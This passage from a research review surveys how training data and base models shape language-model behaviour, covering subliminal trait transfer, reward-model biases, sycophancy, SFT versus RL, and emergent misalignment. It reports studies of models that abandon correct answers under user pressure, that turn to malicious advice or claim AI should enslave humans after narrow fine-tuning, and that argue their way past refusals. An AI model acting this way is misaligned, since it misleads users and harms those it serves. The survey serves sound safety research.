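When teacher and student come from the same model, checking the content of synthetic data is not enough. Builders also need to know which model wrote or labelled each example and to test that model for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. Choosing a teacher from another model family should weaken the hidden signal, but visible bias in the teacher's text can still pass to the student.

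The student's own model may help auditors find hidden traits in a dataset. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that made a dataset most probable. Their method optimises a string of artificial tokens, then asks the model to put them into words. On number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also recovered traits from datasets that had failed to change a student. Some of those students acquired the trait when the team changed how it trained them, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that a dataset is free of hidden traits.

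Tests of the student need to cover more than the teacher's known traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 tests of cities, animals and colours, the student's preference for some other option rose more than its preference for the teacher's. A control student trained on data from a neutral teacher would help separate these shifts from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

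How much this matters in practice is unsettled. The measured effects vary with the trait, model, training method and system prompt. The gain was almost 99 percentage points in one of Tang and colleagues' runs, which used the same Pythia model as teacher and student, but other changes were too small to see in a model's answers. Most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, and it may not show that students acquire a preference. A teacher told to love owls also has the word "owls" in its instructions, and the student may be picking up only that. When Kim and Choi changed "love" to "hate" in the judge's prompt, the judge's bias toward larger or smaller numbers stayed largely the same. The number and paraphrase experiments also trained each student on data from one teacher, whereas developers usually mix many sources, which could weaken the effect.

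## Comparisons across base models and training stages

Some of a model's biases come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning data, and these can survive fine-tuning or affect what the model learns from its labels. To study this, some researchers train different base models on the same fine-tuning data, which shows how much of a bias depends on the base model. Others test one model after each stage of its training. This shows when a bias appears but not which change caused it, because the data, the training method and the amount of training all differ between stages.

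### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether a reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built on. They used exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". In earlier work with this method, they had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

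To see whether this pattern was general, the team tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They asked for the best thing in half of their 54 prompts and the worst thing in the other half. They scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends").

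For "best" prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "worst" prompts. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama.

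A second dictionary gave less consistent results. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but they did so for both the best and the worst thing. This looks more like a general tendency to give those words high scores than a moral preference.

The public reward models also differed in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern as the reward models in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after their developers fine-tuned them.

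To compare the models' whole vocabularies, the team used the result behind DPO, which allows the log ratio of two models' probabilities to serve as a reward. A raw ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log ratio, but its score is almost zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally grew with model size.

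### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. The data were either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another collection, Unified Feedback. With Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off without closing. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 of them to close most of the gap.

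Other gaps lasted longer. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount of training data. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a regularised training method that preserves the underlying model's ability to write text. The method may also have preserved the bias, but Christian and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

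These runs are good evidence that the same labels can produce reward models with different values. The figure of 100,000 pairs is less general, because it comes from one pair of small models, two kinds of value and training with LoRA. One-word answers may also exaggerate the effect, because preference datasets probably contain few of them, so training does little to correct the scores a reward model gives them. The team's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, though.

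Christian and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot. If the bias does carry over to a chatbot trained this way, a base model can influence RLHF both through the chatbot's starting answers, as in the covariance theorem, and through the reward model's scores. The KL penalty can't correct either bias, since it only keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

### Push and firmness

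Most studies that compare training stages concern sycophancy, and they disagree about the stage at which it begins. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions, but a 2023 repeat of one of their tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no such agreement. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, which would fit the bias towards agreement in some human labels.

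Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, attribute part of the disagreement to counting only changed answers. An answer changes when a suggestion has more influence than the model's original preference can withstand, so the team measured the two separately:

firmness = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = firmness − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

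Here a is the model's own answer, x is the suggested answer, and p₀ and p are the probabilities without and with the suggestion. The answer can change to x only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong option, B, 20%. Its firmness, the log of the ratio between these probabilities, is log 3, or 1.10. The user adds "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities become 25% and 50%. The push, the fall in the log ratio, is log 6, or 1.79, and the model now answers B. After fine-tuning, the model gives the correct answer 96% and B 1%, so its firmness is log 96, or 4.56. The same push leaves the correct answer 16 times as probable as B, so the answer doesn't change. Someone who counted only changed answers might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model less sycophantic, even though the user's suggestion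 shifted the log ratio by the same amount.

### Suggestions in the prompt and objections in conversation

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five model lineages: four stages of OLMo 2 7B, three of Tülu 3 8B (which starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base), and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a school science dataset, a dataset of common misconceptions and a set from the 2023 sycophancy paper by Sharma and colleagues. They showed each question alone and then with a sentence that named an option. The 40 kinds of sentence varied in who made the claim, how reliable they were and how forcefully they spoke.

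Fine-tuning made the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second 2 to 20 times as large, but changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Within each model, the push towards a different answer varied much less than the lead did. How often a model changed its answers overall therefore depended mostly on how large its lead was to begin with.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and to some sources more than others. For example, a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Across ten such comparisons, the source with more influence on a base model also had more influence on its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

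This deference was often weak. Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. In base models, a claim from the professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Fine-tuning increased this addition to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but barely changed it in the models based on Llama.

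In the conversation test, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues grouped the questions by how firm the model's answers were. The three base models they could measure gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

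Preference training isn't necessary for this behaviour. Tülu 3 gave way most often after SFT, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage after SFT, but its base version stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so there was no base rate for comparison.

When the user's objection named a wrong option, the fine-tuned models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence appeared in the original prompt. OLMo 2 abandoned even its firmest answers at every fine-tuned stage. The released Qwen2.5 abandoned only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so fine-tuning does not always make a model switch regardless of firmness. The base version of Llama also switched about half the time at every level of firmness. Base and fine-tuned models therefore differ most clearly when the objection offers no alternative.

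### Why earlier studies disagreed

Perez and colleagues measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested models under pressure over several turns of conversation and found that fine-tuning amplified sycophancy. Both results can be correct because they concern different behaviours. That difference doesn't explain the null result for OpenAI's base models, which came from the same kind of test that Perez and colleagues used. Base models therefore probably also differ from one another.

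A larger study supports the distinction between how firmly a model holds an answer and how far pressure pushes it. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. In matched pairs of base and fine-tuned models, fine-tuning raised the median lead of the true answer by 10.75 units of log-odds and reduced the share of answers that changed under pressure from 23.3% to 16.3%. When shifts under pressure were measured relative to the spread of each model's own leads, fine-tuned models were not detectably harder to move. Six of the 23 fine-tuned models did worse than their base versions under the most effective kind of pressure, and five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

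*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about base models. It tested seven kinds of misleading cue, such as suggested answers and distracting facts. Four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2–3.9% as often as their fine-tuned versions did. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to measuring changed answers. But base models are less firm, so by that reasoning they should change their answers more often.

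Gupta and colleagues' counting method may matter more. They compared total numbers of changed answers, and counted a change only if the model had been right without the cue. A base model that coped badly with the prompt format would have had few changes that could count. Their measurements of internal activations also fit better with Yao and colleagues' results. In base models, suggested answers left the clearest trace, and the other cues left only weak ones.

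The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base version changed its answers about one and a half times as often as its fine-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier fine-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but could not test it. If they are right, synthetic data can transfer behaviour learned in fine-tuning to a base model.

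Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that many base models also abandon a position when they meet an opposing opinion. They followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, giving each model a moral scenario and a verdict they wrote for it. They measured how much more often the model dropped this verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began including instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

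The planted verdicts may explain part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues. A model may have no firm preference for a verdict that someone else wrote, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the model itself had chosen. Moral scenarios also differ from factual questions. But the OLMo 3 result shows that a base model can already have been trained on the kind of data used in fine-tuning.

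### The effect of each fine-tuning stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each training stage. The first test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The second measured agreement with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third measured habits such as validating the user or avoiding direct advice. The table shows the scores in per cent.

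| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
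| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had the largest effect on advice, raising the scores by 27 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the models' sycophancy scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. That comparison understates how much the later stages added on the opinion test, where a neutral model would score 50%. OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above at the end of training. Most of that increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

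These results show that much of the sycophancy appears before preference training, but they don't rule out preference labels as a cause. Models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this data could have passed on the effects of that training.

The effect of a stage also depends on its data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after, a much larger increase than Yang and colleagues found for the same stage. Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, which had already pushed the rate to 60.5% before DPO and may have left less room for an increase.

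The researchers traced most of the rise to the pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. Tülu 3's original preference data slightly reduced sycophancy, but training on new answers to the same prompts from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. This is strong evidence that the choice of models used to write the answers can determine whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy.

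### Small models and one-letter answers

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the intermediate versions. Yao and colleagues repeated their test of claims in the prompt on Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. Fine-tuning increased firmness at every size, and the effect was no smaller in larger models. Leading commercial models are newer and may behave differently.

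Yao et al., Gupta et al. and De Marez et al. all used multiple-choice questions and inferred the model's preference from the probabilities it gave the answer options. In nearly all of Yao et al.'s tests, the most probable letter matched the one the model then wrote. But a model that reasons before answering might recover from a misleading suggestion, or find arguments for it. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure the validation and indirect advice that rose sharply after SFT in Yang et al.'s study.

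### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. According to a summary in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), later work found that fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

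Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the claim measurable. They defined the complexity of a task T, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain training examples, a small weight update or a prompt, so all three kinds of adaptation can be compared in bits. No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, and further training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis can therefore both be right if they are considering different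 levels of performance.

Comparisons of base models support part of the hypothesis. Preferences for agency or communion persisted through a good deal of preference training, and the ranking of sources barely changed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also found that an internal direction for sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining and could still steer the fine-tuned model.

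A model can represent a habit without showing it, and fine-tuning strongly affects when the habit appears. Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted which questions would make a released model give way under pressure, after accounting for its behaviour without pressure. In six models, the DPO checkpoint removed 85–98% of the remaining prediction error, while the base checkpoint removed at most 15%. In one scenario, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance that the model dropped the planted verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's fine-tuned model, although both started from the same Llama base.

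Testing a related model is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which Tülu 3 70B gave way most. A list based on its DPO version was 90% correct, while one based on another model built on the same base model was 50% correct.

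## How well models fine-tuned on example answers handle new tasks

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers should learn the stronger model's style but little of its knowledge. Experiments in 2023 found roughly this. Later work with more detailed example answers found much broader gains, but also side effects on subjects far removed from the examples.

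### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned one 81%, while a second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

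The students' factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of that drop may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer can fail. Another copy of LLaMA 13B, trained on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, scored 27. Imitation therefore worked for a narrow skill that the data covered. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data, and that improving the base model was more promising.

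### Copying a teacher's reasoning

The ChatGPT answers of 2023 gave conclusions with little of the reasoning behind them. Many current datasets contain reasoning traces, where the teacher model writes out its steps, including false starts, before answering. A student model trained on these traces can imitate the procedure as well as the answer.

A model fine-tuned on example answers imitates their style very closely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that before training, a Qwen3 8B model backtracked in every trace, meaning that it abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another. Only 10.6% of the training traces, written by Kimi K3, contained backtracking, and after supervised fine-tuning, 12.6% of the Qwen model's traces did. Kimi K3 had been shown the correct product of each reaction and told to be concise, so the way the dataset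 was built may have removed a useful habit.

The strongest teacher model is not always the best one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) attributes such failures to small deviations that build up over a long trace. If a student has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, it has a 37% chance of still being on the path after 100 steps and a 5% chance after 300. A student that leaves the path has to continue from a position that was not in its training, and traces without backtracking contain no examples of how to recover.

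### The claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model trains on its own attempts, mistakes included. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with fine-tuning on example answers, using tasks whose rules could be changed. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Other tests kept the rules but changed the city or the colour of the cards.

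The team first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks. For new directions, the score is the percentage of correct steps.

| Changed task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
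| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT in every comparison, but on the four rule changes it added only 3 to 11 points to the starting model's score. In text navigation, nearly 80 of the 90 points between the two methods came from SFT destroying an ability the starting model already had, so the contrast in the paper's title partly reflects forgetting.

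SFT was also necessary. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed because the automatic check could not score the model's rambling answers. But too much SFT was harmful. Once a model had been overtrained on the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one.

### Longer training, better answers and stronger models

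Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that many reported failures to generalise come from experimental conditions. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3 32B, keeping only traces with correct answers. After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B improved greatly at mathematics, but its gains elsewhere were small and its instruction-following got worse. This matched earlier studies. When training continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction-following fell, then recovered and ended above those of the base model, so stopping during the dip would have suggested that SFT doesn't generalise.

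The team then kept the schedule and changed the answers. The table gives final scores for Qwen3 14B in per cent.

| Training answers | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
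| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game with long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In the number game Countdown, players combine a few given numbers to reach a target, which teaches hardly any mathematics. Training on Countdown traces still nearly tripled the score on competition problems, which is good evidence that procedures such as checking and backtracking carry over. Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, since many skip steps, but the solutions also differ from the model-written ones in authorship and style. The result is a reason for caution about one public collection that other studies of SFT have used, rather than about human answers in general.

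The results also depended on the base model. When fine-tuned on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. The smaller model also kept writing very long answers, apparently because it had copied the length of the training traces but not their reasoning.

### Matching the number of attempts

Another objection is that SFT usually gets less data than reinforcement learning, which typically samples eight attempts at each problem while SFT uses one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on 12 tests of other subjects from the base model's 33.8 to 43.8.

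| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many attempts as reinforcement learning used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model already trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The second column gives results for training on about 138,000 attempts. About 71% of them have a wrong final answer, yet including them helped, perhaps because they contain many correct steps. More computation doesn't explain the gain, because repeating a smaller set of attempts until the total amount of training was about the same gave lower scores.

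SFT's lead of 44.4 to 43.8 over reinforcement learning is too small to show that SFT is better, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and the team trained each model only once. A repeat with Qwen3 8B gave 42.6 for the best mixture and 42.5 for reinforcement learning. The experiment does show that SFT can match reinforcement learning, but 90% of the answers in the best mixture for Qwen2.5 came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained. SFT was therefore passing on the results of that training to a fresh copy of the base model.

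The low scores from fine-tuning on Qwen3 14B's answers also need careful interpretation. In the first column, 6.3 of the 8.9 points separating them from reinforcement learning come from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, on which the SFT model scored about 1%. Guessing would score around 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the grader could read. On the other ten tests, the base model averaged 37.5, the SFT model 41.7 and the reinforcement learning model 44.7, a much smaller difference in ability between the last two.

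### Why rare solution methods matter

Two datasets might each contain 1,000 correct solutions to probability problems. In the first, 990 solutions add up the cases directly and 10 subtract the chance that the event doesn't happen from one. In the second, 600 add and 400 subtract. A new problem asks for the chance of at least one six in ten rolls of a die. Addition needs ten cases, while subtraction gives 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%, in one line. If a model uses each method as often as its fine-tuning data does, it tries subtraction in 1% of attempts after the first dataset and 40% after the second. Over eight independent attempts, its chance of trying subtraction at least once is 8% with the first dataset and 98% with the second.

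A larger dataset helps in a similar way. A method that appears in one solution in a thousand turns up about 15 times among 15,000 solutions and 138 times among 138,000. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in their data and found 138, most of them uncommon. When they trained only on solutions that used the more common methods, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40. This shows that students learn rare methods from the data, but not how many of those questions they could have answered another way.

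The paper also proves a version of this for a very small network. After SFT, the network solves new problems that need a method common in the data but fails on at least half of those that need a rare one. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct method equally, and the network learns them all. But the proof assumes that the network starts out equally likely to use each method, while a real base model is much more likely to use some than others. As the theory of mode collapse showed, equal rewards can then leave a rare correct answer as rare, relative to other correct answers, as it was before training.

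### Selecting for different routes

A developer can also increase variety without enlarging the dataset. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, sorted verified solutions by the sequence of steps from problem to answer. They selected two equal-sized sets from the same pool, one with widely varied sequences and one with similar sequences. They trained a copy of OLMo 3 7B on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

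The main measure was pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting credit for it, so pass@8 reflects how many problems a model can sometimes solve more than how reliably it solves them.

The model trained on diverse routes scored 16.9 points higher than the other model on types of puzzle absent from the SFT data. Those puzzles did appear in the later reinforcement learning, so they were not wholly new tasks. Across all the puzzles, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other solved. Diverse selection still helped when a single teacher model had written every solution, raising pass@8 on ten mathematics tests by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

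These gains are relative to a deliberately narrow selection. On three public datasets, the method improved the average score by 1.2% to 10.8% over random selection and four other rules. The OLMo result also comes from a single training run per dataset.

The proposed explanation concerns what happens in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. If the chance of success is p, eight attempts give a mixture of successes and failures with probability

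1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

GRPO learns only from problems that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest therefore gives it nothing to learn from. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same accuracy but gets mixed results on 99% of them. In the experiment, the diverse model had mixed results on 54.7% of problems before reinforcement learning, and the other model had mixed results on 46.9%. This is weak support for the explanation, because the difference is only five problems out of 64.

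Varied answers alone don't ensure that a model generalises well. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama models gave more varied answers than Qwen models but generalised worse when reinforcement learning had few examples or unreliable rewards. The Llama models' written steps often failed to support their answers. SFT on reasoning traces corrected this in a small Llama model, but SFT on final solutions alone did not. The two studies are compatible because the diverse routes in the other study were all verified solutions, whereas Llama's varied answers included reasoning that didn't justify the conclusion.

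### Emergent misalignment

A model can also generalise too broadly from its fine-tuning examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, first posted in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The group published a further account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

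*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments in which training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not produce the effect. According to a referee's summary in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, the effect was also absent when users had deliberately asked for insecure code. Flawed code therefore produces the effect only when the context makes it a harmful answer.

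A simplified calculation shows how context could have this effect. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of two characters, a careful programmer with a weight of 99.9% and a malicious one with a weight of 0.1%. The careful programmer writes insecure code 5% of the time, and the malicious one 90% of the time. Each insecure example therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18, and after three examples its weight is 85%. If the user asks for insecure code for a lesson, both characters supply it, so the weights don't change. A real model can also learn to write insecure code as a separate habit, which may be why most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions remained acceptable.

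*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence for such an account. The researchers identified a group of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that represent a kind of character. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced the rate to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

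### When narrow training spreads

Training on risky financial advice can also produce the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), it raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes that different datasets produce different kinds of bad behaviour.

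In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Earlier studies had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. The existence of emergent misalignment is therefore well supported, but the rate measured with one dataset does not reliably predict the rate with another.

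The starting model influences where narrow training does damage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations before this training to predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. When they varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere.

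Even harmless examples can make a model less safe. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, models trained on long mathematics traces became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often justified complying, for example by deciding that the request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of their responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same answers without traces and 6.3% in the base model. Longer responses have more room for a rationalisation, which may inflate the first figure, but the models trained without traces also lost much less of their safety. The models trained on traces seem to have applied the persistence that helps with hard problems to getting around refusals.

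### Data or training method

In Hou and colleagues' larger comparison, the data mattered far more than the training objective. Changing the source of the SFT answers moved the average score by 7 points, while replacing reinforcement learning with SFT on the RL-trained model's attempts moved it by 0.1. The controls for emergent misalignment also suggest that the data matters more, since changing the context in the examples removed the effect under the same kind of training.

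The training method still matters because it determines which data the model sees. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so the examples suit its abilities, and GRPO ignores problems that are far too easy or too hard. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that filtering SFT data narrows the gap between the two methods. In Chu and colleagues' card game, both methods trained the model under a single rule, so a lack of variety in the rules can't explain why only SFT made it worse. A more likely cause is that SFT trains the model on prepared answers rather than its own attempts.

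A separate teacher model can supply reasoning that the student would rarely produce alone. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests. The two runs used the same problems and number of updates, but not the same amount of computation. Hou and colleagues gained little from training on Qwen3 14B's answers, but they used an older base model, a fifth of the learning rate and a single pass through the data. With one answer per problem, their run may have stopped while performance was in the dip that longer training can overcome.

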